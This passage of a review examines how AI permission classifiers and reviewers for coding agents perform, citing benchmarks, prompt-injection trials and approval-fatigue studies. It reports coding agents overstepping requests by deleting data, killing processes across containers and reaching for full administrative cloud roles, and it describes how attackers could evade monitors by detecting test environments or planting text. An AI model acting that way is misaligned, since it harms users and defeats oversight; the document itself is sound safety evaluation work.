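The often-quoted 99.3% recall excludes injections that delete or tamper with data. Including them lowers recall to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, but that would mean some of the test's labels were wrong. The MonitoringBench figure is also easier to achieve than the others, because it counts a success if the reviewer would reject at least one action in a sequence.

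OpenAI measured Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions it generated, while Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% on real ones it collected. Nobody has run both reviewers on the same set, so readers can't tell from these rates which one misses fewer. OpenAI also doesn't report how many cases it used, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its rate.

The block rate in OpenAI's usability figures depends heavily on the denominator. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, which implies a block rate of 0.9%. Across all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox, it approved 99.93% and blocked 0.07%. The 99.1% figure comes from requests that users had approved. Users who approve without reading will have let some dangerous requests through, so a few of auto-review's blocks may have been correct.

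### Testing again after a fix

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, gave Anthropic some of the successful ones and withheld others. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier.

The attacks that Apollo withheld are the better test because Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to fit them. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 withheld attacks, the new one would miss about eight, including two that the old one had caught. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

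Anthropic warns that 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It gives no false-block rate for the strengthened version on this test, so the classifier may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more actions of every kind.

### Changing only the evidence of permission

A classifier can score well on many tests just by learning which operations are usually dangerous. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs that prevents this. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund or a deployment, in four contexts. The operation's arguments stay the same, and only the evidence of permission changes. In two contexts the operation is permitted, perhaps because someone delegated the authority or handed over the task. In the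 other two it is forbidden, for instance because the delegation has ended, so a reviewer that always allows or always blocks is wrong half the time.

Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues tested eight reviewers on 160 contexts. Two made no errors, while the worst allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. That reviewer was a model trained to detect harmful content, and a forbidden refund contains nothing offensive. The test did not include auto mode or Auto-review, and its scenarios give the reviewer all the evidence in writing, which a coding session may not do.

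The benchmark also exposed blocks caused by unusable output rather than by the model's judgement. In one run, a small model had to return its decisions in a structured format. No forbidden operation went through, but the model had denied only 22 of the 80. It gave no usable answer for the other 58, and the system blocked them by default. It also completed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. After the researchers enforced the format, it completed 71, and still no forbidden operation went through. Claude Code also denies a call when its classifier returns no usable verdict, so anyone testing it should count those denials separately.

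On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, one model wrongly approved a single request. Requiring a second model's approval prevented that error but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had approved.

A team can build its own version of this test from the branch deletion by pairing `git push origin --delete feature/login` with four short conversations. In the first, the user asks for the deletion and names the branch and the server. In the second, the user approves the agent's proposal to delete the branch. In the third, the user asks only to delete old branches. In the fourth, the user earlier approved deleting a different branch. The classifier should allow the call in the first two conversations and block it in the last two.

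Clearer written rules can reduce misses and false blocks at once. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, labelled 2,643 tool calls against 28 rules and kept part of the set sealed until the end. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised recall for all 23 models available for that comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false blocks for 21 of them. For one model, recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while false blocks fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. The calls were synthetic and Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field, but the effect is large enough to suggest that a team should test the classifier with its own rules, and test it again when it rewrites them.

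### How often agents attempt dangerous actions

The share of a classifier's blocks that are justified also depends on how common dangerous calls are, which no published study has measured for ordinary coding work.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in subject. The researchers ran four coding agents on 500 harmless requests, about 7,500 runs in all, and recorded whether the agent did something outside the request. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains the only copy of a production password file. The share of runs with an overeager action ranged from 0.2% for OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing, to 27.7% for Claude Code, and also depended on the model.

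These rates don't describe everyday use, because every scenario contained a trap, and Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a scripted reckless agent set off more traps than a scripted cautious one. They also ran the agents without a permission classifier. When people checked 50 of the runs, they found that about a quarter of those the scoring program had marked as overeager were not. All of these errors were in one type of scenario.

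The study also found that a test can hide the behaviour it is meant to measure. Claude Code with one model overstepped in none of 76 scenarios when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but in 17.1% without that passage. (The similarity to Anthropic's 17% is a coincidence.) In a larger test that also varied the wording and the files, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

*SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of its harmless tasks, but its method searches for scenarios that provoke such behaviour. Anthropic graded a sample of real sessions, all of which its safety systems had already flagged. Of those in auto mode, 2.4% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate among all sessions is presumably much lower.

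### From error rates to numbers of blocks

Without a measured rate, a team has to assume one. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous, and that Anthropic's rates of 0.4% and 17% apply to them:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | about 8 | about 2 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | about 40 | about 9,950 | 9,990 |

Eight of the roughly 48 blocks are correct. A developer who sees about five mistaken blocks for each correct one might conclude that the classifier is useless, although it has stopped most of the dangerous calls.

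The general formula is

share of blocks that are correct = d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

where d is the share of calls that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. The result depends heavily on d:

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

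The uncertainty about the miss rate has much less effect on the share of blocks that are correct. With 10 dangerous calls, a miss rate between 9% and 30% gives a share between 15% and 19%. The uncertainty matters more for the number of dangerous calls that get through, which would range from about one to three.

By the same arithmetic, the first stage alone would make about 850 false blocks and catch about nine of the 10 dangerous calls. The second stage removes about 810 of those false blocks but lets one more dangerous call through. That is probably a good trade if the worst a missed call can do is lose an afternoon of work, but probably not if the agent can delete a production database.

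A team can measure the rate of dangerous calls, rather than assume it, by labeling a random sample of its own logged calls, including those the classifier allowed. The sample has to be large. If 3,000 sampled calls include no dangerous ones, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below the one in 1,000 assumed in this example.

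## Testing what a classifier cannot see

A reviewer can only judge whether the user authorised an action if it knows what the action will do. A file edit contains the change it will make, but a shell command may only name a program, whose effects depend on its code and the files it finds. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm gets past reviewers because they can't see what a command will do. They also built a system that runs each command before deciding whether to keep the result.

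### The same command in two workspaces

In one example, a user asks the agent to remove the build artifacts (files that the compiler produced and can produce again) and recompile the project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the Makefile's `clean` entry deletes only the `build/` folder, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. The request and the command are the same in both workspaces, so a reviewer that reads only those cannot tell the two cases apart.

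Auto mode's classifier is in nearly this position. It can see a script that the agent wrote during the session, but not a Makefile that was already in the project. Anthropic says that Claude Code omits file reads and their results from the requests it sends to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't see the Makefile's contents even if the agent reads the file and notices a danger before running the command.

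The classifier has a rule for commands whose text shows that information is missing. If the agent proposes `rm -rf "$VAR"` and nothing in the conversation shows what the variable contains, the classifier blocks the deletion. The agent can then try again with the path written out. The rule doesn't apply to `make clean`, because nothing in the command's text shows that information is missing. Claude Code's automatic `git status` check probably doesn't help either, because it runs only after Claude Code recognises that a command could discard uncommitted work.

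Codex's Auto-review could read the Makefile, but in the usual setup it never gets the command, because the deletion stays inside the project. The sandbox would still protect `.git`, so the user could recover any committed code.

### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues call their system Caper, short for "consequence-aware permission". It handles each shell command in five steps:

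1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection. The agent does not see the output yet.
3. It condenses this record into a short report of the effects.
4. A separate model, the approver, reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
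5. If the approver allows it, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command runs only once, because Caper keeps the state that the trial run produced.

The report lists changed files, attempted connections, printed output and any reading of credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. If a process printed something or tried to send it, the report also names the files the process had read beforehand, which may show where the data came from. On one test set, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record. The report never contains credential values, and the approver has instructions not to obey any text in the report.

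In one test task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, but the command also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because data might be lost without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

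### Dangerous tasks and their harmless twins

The first test set consists of 682 shell tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark of coding agents. Each task gives the agent a legitimate request in a project where careless work causes a specific harm, such as leaking a credential. In 275 tasks the danger comes from planted instructions, in 174 from the agent's own mistakes, and in 233 from an explicit request that the project's state shows to be dangerous.

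Wu and colleagues built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks for something ordinary and names the tool to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request did not mention. The damaging code may be in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, in which the tool does only its job, so any block of the twin's command is a false block.

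| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on the hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The harm figures give the share of tasks that ended in damage. They are not miss rates, because an agent sometimes avoids the danger without help from a reviewer.

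In the hidden-damage tasks, auto mode blocked the harmful command 3.9% of the time and blocked the same command equally often in the harmless twins, so it showed no ability to tell the two cases apart. Caper, in the researchers' harness, blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones.

Harm was lower with auto mode than without approval, but this is weak evidence that the classifier helped. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on both test sets (on SABER, 12.2–18.0% with auto mode and 16.6–23.1% without approval). The agent without approval also ran in a different harness from Claude Code, which may have changed its behaviour. On the hidden-damage tasks, auto mode ended with nine fewer harmed projects than no approval, but it blocked the harmful command in only four, so something else must explain part of the difference.

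The fairest comparison is between the two systems that ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and reviewing model. There, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut harm on the hidden-damage tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%, which is far too large to be chance. The improvement on SABER was smaller and uneven. Information leaks fell from 18.5% to 2.2% of the tasks that tested for them, while destruction of data rose from 13.0% to 18.2%. Each of these categories has about a hundred tasks or fewer, so the rise may be chance.

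Four other reviewers that judge text did no better than auto mode. Three were models built to detect unsafe content or actions, and the fourth was CARE, a checker that relies mainly on rules. With these reviewers, harm still occurred in 15.0% to 18.8% of the SABER tasks and in 62.7% to 94.1% of the hidden-damage tasks.

An agent that is shown the effects of its commands does not always undo the harmful ones on its own. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. On the hidden-damage tasks, 35.3% of the 102 runs still ended in harm. The agent undid something in 66 runs, and three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. Undoing changes also cannot reverse some kinds of harm, such as sending a credential to an outside server.

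Wu and colleagues changed SABER's scoring rules after finding that the original rules marked some harmless commands as harmful. Caper also had a lower harm rate than auto mode under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with 16.0%. The SABER rates leave out tasks for which any of these systems lacked a final verdict.

### More conversation or better evidence

Caper's approver differs from auto mode's classifier in several ways, so the main results do not show which difference matters. Wu and colleagues therefore changed what the approver could read while keeping the model and its instructions the same. These are the results on YoloFS-Ext:

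| What the approver read | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the report, more context reduced harm but also led to more false blocks. When the approver saw only the command, it judged harmless tools by how the command looked. Among these tools, it blocked all of the scripts and compiled programs, but only 11.5% of the Makefiles and none of the script chains, both of which the agent started with `make go`.

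A model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it refers to. Using these predictions prevented slightly more harm than observation did, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins, including every compiled program, whose code the model could not read. Letting a reviewer read more files may therefore prevent more harm without reducing how often it blocks harmless commands.

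The approver did best when it had the observed effects but not the user's request, probably because of how the test was designed. The damage always hits a file that the request neither names nor produces, so the approver can usually recognise it without knowing what the user asked for. But the branch deletion has the same effect whether or not the user wanted it, so an approver needs the conversation to tell whether it was authorised.

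The report's usefulness also depends on how well the approver can interpret it. Showing a weaker approver the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%. Removing the changed lines from the report raised harm with the stronger approver from 7.8% to 13.7%, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file whose size had changed.

### Delay, and effects that Caper cannot undo

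The median approval on SABER took 3.2 seconds, and 95% took no more than 6.4 seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent running the model, since the same approver took 3.3 seconds without the report. The snapshot and related steps added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten approvals per task, the total delay is roughly half a minute.

Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent safely completed, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. It blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. SABER has no harmless twins, so we can't tell how many of those blocks were mistaken. The 1.0% false-block rate comes from small synthetic projects, and real builds with messier side effects could produce more false blocks.

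Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the coding agent. The auto mode results therefore measure its rules and inputs with another company's model making the decisions. Anthropic's model might block more or fewer commands, but it would lack the same information. The results are also limited because each system attempted each task only once.

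Caper covers only shell commands, so a harmful edit to a configuration file would still skip the check, much like the unreviewed edits in the ambiguous-prompt study. Restoring a snapshot can't reverse anything outside the container, so Caper switches the network off. If the agent proposes `git push origin --delete feature/login`, the report can show an attempted connection to the Git server, but not who owns the branch or whether it is merged. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a stand-in server that records each request and returns a placeholder. Downloads from package registries are easier to allow because the files stay in the container and a rollback removes them.

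The experiment did not include an attacker who knew about Caper and adapted to it. Such an attacker could write code that behaves differently when it detects a test environment, or that waits until later to do damage. They could also plant text that reaches the approver through the report. Caper's low harm rates apply to hidden damage that happens on the first run, and provide little evidence about attacks designed to evade observation.

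A team can try the twin test on its own build commands. The tester makes two disposable copies of a project, edits the build script in one so that it also deletes a dummy file, and asks the agent to run the build in each copy. If the classifier allows both builds, the team has to rely on the sandbox and backups to limit the damage from a bad build script.

### A prompt-injection trial with almost nothing to block

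Auto mode's classifier also does not see text that an attacker plants in a file or web page, though Anthropic argues that it rarely needs to. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against such attacks.

The trial used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and the testers ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done serious harm outside a test, for example by leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The results below come from software versions that were current on 17 July 2026:

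| Agent | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero attack success rate in auto mode is weak evidence of what its classifier adds, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the bypass average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode also includes the program that looks for planted instructions in tool results, so even this small difference cannot be attributed to the classifier alone.

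The trial is more informative about Codex, where the success rate was about two-thirds lower under Auto-review than under Full Access. But Full Access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the trial does not show how much of the reduction came from Auto-review's judgement.

The gap between the two companies' products also seems to come largely from their models. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a different benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. There is one hint that auto mode helps. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5's system card reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on.

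The Trajectory Labs results are limited because the attackers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models tested. An attacker who could practise against a current model and its classifier might do better. Ten runs of one scenario are also less informative than ten different scenarios. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, then at 95% confidence, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still produce a successful attack within ten runs.

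The comparison with Codex may also be out of date. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the trial did not test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes later attacks on auto mode that a security researcher reported as successful. The attacks were outside this test set, and his samples were small. He says Anthropic replied that the classifier was best-effort.

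### The objection that classifiers are not deterministic

When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he did not trust AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is non-deterministic. A model may give different verdicts on the same input, and nobody can list in advance everything it will allow. He preferred a sandbox that predictably restricts files and network connections. He also pointed out that auto mode allows the agent to install a project's declared packages, so it would not protect a user if someone had tampered with one of them.

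In August, after Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but he still wanted independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package that looks like a normal part of a project's setup. The command gives no sign of what such a package will do, which is the problem Wu and colleagues measured. Willison's response is to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

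Both systems' developers largely accept the premise. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but argues that a classifier can be useful without being flawless and that the relevant comparison for many users is bypass mode. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and does not recommend replacing such review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

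Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Its verdicts are less predictable but can reflect what the user meant and how an action fits the situation. The researchers do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. In OpenAI's own tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions.

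Variation between runs matters most when an attacker can keep trying. In Schneier's figures, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, about 38% would succeed within 15, so some attacks probably fail almost every time while others work more often. These figures describe the agent's model, but a classifier's miss rate for single attempts likewise understates the risk from someone who can repeat or vary an attack.

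Making a classifier deterministic would not solve this. A model that always classified `make clean` the same way would still be wrong in one of the two workspaces, and an attacker who found a gap could use it every time. The denylists that Chen and Lin studied are deterministic and still don't completely block most operations. Willison's argument is strongest for limits that don't depend on interpreting a command, such as a sandbox without network access.

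## Comparing interruptions, output and harm

The cost of a permission system depends largely on who settles the calls that its fixed rules leave open:

| Who settles an open call | If the call is harmless | If the call is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The agent waits for an answer | It runs if the person approves it |
| Nobody, so the harness refuses | The agent finds another way or fails | It does not run |
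| A classifier | It runs after a short delay, or the agent retries after a false block | It runs if the classifier misses the danger |

Most published comparisons measure the classifier against a person, usually one who clicks through prompts rather than an expert who studies each command. Anthropic explicitly asks whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user. Many users fall short of even that baseline because they have turned off some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

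### How many prompts each approach removes

A static control can remove most prompts without any model. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing, which let commands inside the sandbox run without approval, cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic does not say how many people or prompts the figure covers. There were also many prompts to begin with, because Claude Code then required approval for all but a few commands, such as `echo` and `cat`. A team with good allow rules would have had fewer prompts to remove.

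OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions makes it possible to separate the sandbox's contribution from the reviewer's:

| Setup | Times a person has to answer |
|---|---|
| A prompt for every action (hypothetical) | 10,000 |
| Sandbox, with a person reviewing requests to leave it | 720 |
| Sandbox, with Auto-review | 3 |

Of 10,000 actions, the sandbox handles 9,280. Auto-review denies seven of the other 720, and three of those denials need an answer from the user. Trębacz and colleagues estimate roughly 200 times fewer stops overall than with manual approval. They warn that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox settings. Three stops are also too few to support a precise ratio.

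*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The figure covers all Claude Code usage, but users largely chose their own mode. Part of the difference may come from the kind of work, since someone who plans to leave an agent running overnight has a good reason to choose auto mode.

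One of the customers, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial by auto mode. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on its own staff's calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto would have to label its denials as correct or mistaken to learn whether they were useful.

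### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. It concluded that many people approve commands by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and a reviewer who never reads approves 100%. A user who rejects 3% of those prompts rejects 30, and at most one of those rejections prevents harm. The others might be about a wrong file name or a test the user did not want to run.

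The contrast with plans shows that users do push back when they have something to object to. A plan gives them much more to object to than a prompt to run the tests, because it lays out a whole approach, and a developer can dislike one part of it without thinking it dangerous. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed better commands, or the people who stayed with manual prompts may have differed from those who left.

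Developers' own accounts support Anthropic's conclusion better than the approval rates do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how often each developer approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share giving those answers ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

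Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who knew of neither (43%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the association remained after they adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

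The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general. Approving without close review is sometimes sensible, for instance when the agent reruns a harmless command, but it is harder to justify for the 21% who often do so when the request is to read secrets.

Reading approval prompts carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the user had turned prompts off or otherwise approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often approval fails.

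### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Measuring attention directly requires showing people a dangerous command and seeing whether they stop it. Anthropic paid a research vendor to do this with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it was harmless. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

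The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six, which is enough to complete the table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

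If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the testers' review would therefore have raised the classifier's catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, while requiring a prompt at every step.

The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Some commands may have looked harmless to both. If more attentive testers had caught half of the classifier's 116 misses, the combined catch rate would have been 94.5%.

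The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor timed the swap at random, and testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

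The study's main weakness is that the testers had nothing at stake. The project was not theirs, no colleague depended on it, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. An engineer working on their own production database would probably catch more than 13.6%, but how much more is uncertain. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

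The choice of commands also gave the classifier an advantage. Most of its misses come from misjudging whether the user consented to an action, but these commands were clearly dangerous and had replaced ordinary steps in a coding task, so it could block them without settling that question. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they cannot show which reviewer blocks more harmless ones.

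The study had no group working under a strict static policy. In Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, the harness would have refused any planted command that no allow rule covered, without having to detect that it was dangerous. It would also have refused every harmless command that the policy's author had forgotten to allow.

Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

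### Serious harm in flagged sessions

For evidence from real work, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10:

- **Severity of harm:** 0 meant something easily reversed in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.
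- **Explicitness of the request:** this separated harm that the user had asked for from harm that the agent caused with less explicit direction.

Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% included harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic says auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the testers, these users had real projects at stake. But they had chosen their permission mode, and people may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for production-level harm, even if manual review is better. Auto mode sessions may also run longer and include more actions,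 which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

Differences in how many sessions the safety systems flag could also distort the comparison. For example, auto and manual mode could each have 10,000 sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 24 of them. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 380 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% in manual mode, even though both modes were equally harmful. This could happen if attempts that auto mode blocked still caused the safety systems to flag the session. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

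The figures are consistent with auto mode preventing harm but do not show how much it prevents. They would be much more convincing if Anthropic had assigned the mode at random or graded a random sample of all sessions.

Anthropic also describes actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one case, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. In cases like these, one correct block can prevent enough harm to justify many false ones. A narrower credential would also have stopped the second action.

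### More pull requests

Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It does not say whether they are compared with colleagues who use other modes or with their own earlier work. Enthusiastic users may adopt a new mode sooner and also produce more, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

The number of pull requests is also an incomplete measure of output, because someone has to review them. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half of the developers reported a reduced workload but also found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. A permission system that lets the agent work faster may therefore move the bottleneck from approving commands to reviewing code.

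The customers in Vorwerck's article say they can now hand over different kinds of work. An engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Under manual approval, the agent would have stopped at the first prompt after he left. A static policy could support the same job if its rules and sandbox covered every command the agent needed, but somebody would have to know those commands beforehand. A platform manager at Garner Health said that keeping lists of approved commands by hand was tedious, and watched Claude Code reject commands that joined several programs together.

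Anthropic selected and published these accounts, but they include some limits on the classifier. Engineers at Nuro still deny the most dangerous commands outright, and some people at Nuro and Garner Health want to approve anything the agent sends to others.

### What happens when a control is switched on

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, shows the trade-off between finished work and prevented harm more clearly because the researchers chose the settings. They gave coding agents legitimate tasks in projects that also contained misleading or malicious material. In one task, the maintenance notes presented emptying a job queue as a necessary step in a repair. Programs then checked separately whether the agent had done the requested work and whether the attack had taken effect.

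They ran 23 tasks in six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with the same model, GLM-5.2, as the agent. Each task ran ten times per setting. The table shows the share of checks that passed, before and after switching on each control:

| Control | Requested work | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews permission requests | 95.4% → 77.1% | 95.6% → 29.2% |
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
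| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| Command allowlist | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Command denylist | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Limits on file paths | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |

The controls can't be reliably ranked from this table because each was tested on its own set of two to four tasks, so the denylist and the reviewer faced different attacks. Comparisons within a row are sounder, but the hundreds of checks still come from very few tasks, and different tasks could give quite different numbers.

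The reviewer was Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that is not the one used in auto mode or Auto-review. Its effect depended heavily on the harness. In Gemini CLI, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3.3%, while completed work fell by only 2.3 percentage points. In Qwen Code, it stopped every attack, but completed work fell from 94.6% to 50.0%. In Codex, 81.7% of attacks still succeeded, perhaps because the harness sent fewer of the relevant actions for review.

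How much the static controls reduced output depended on what the tasks needed. Under network isolation, 162 fewer checks passed, and 161 of those involved network access that the task required. Results for checks on local code hardly changed. A policy that allowed the package registry would have preserved more of the work, but it might have let some attacks through. In one task, installing the required packages also triggered a malicious program that sent data out.

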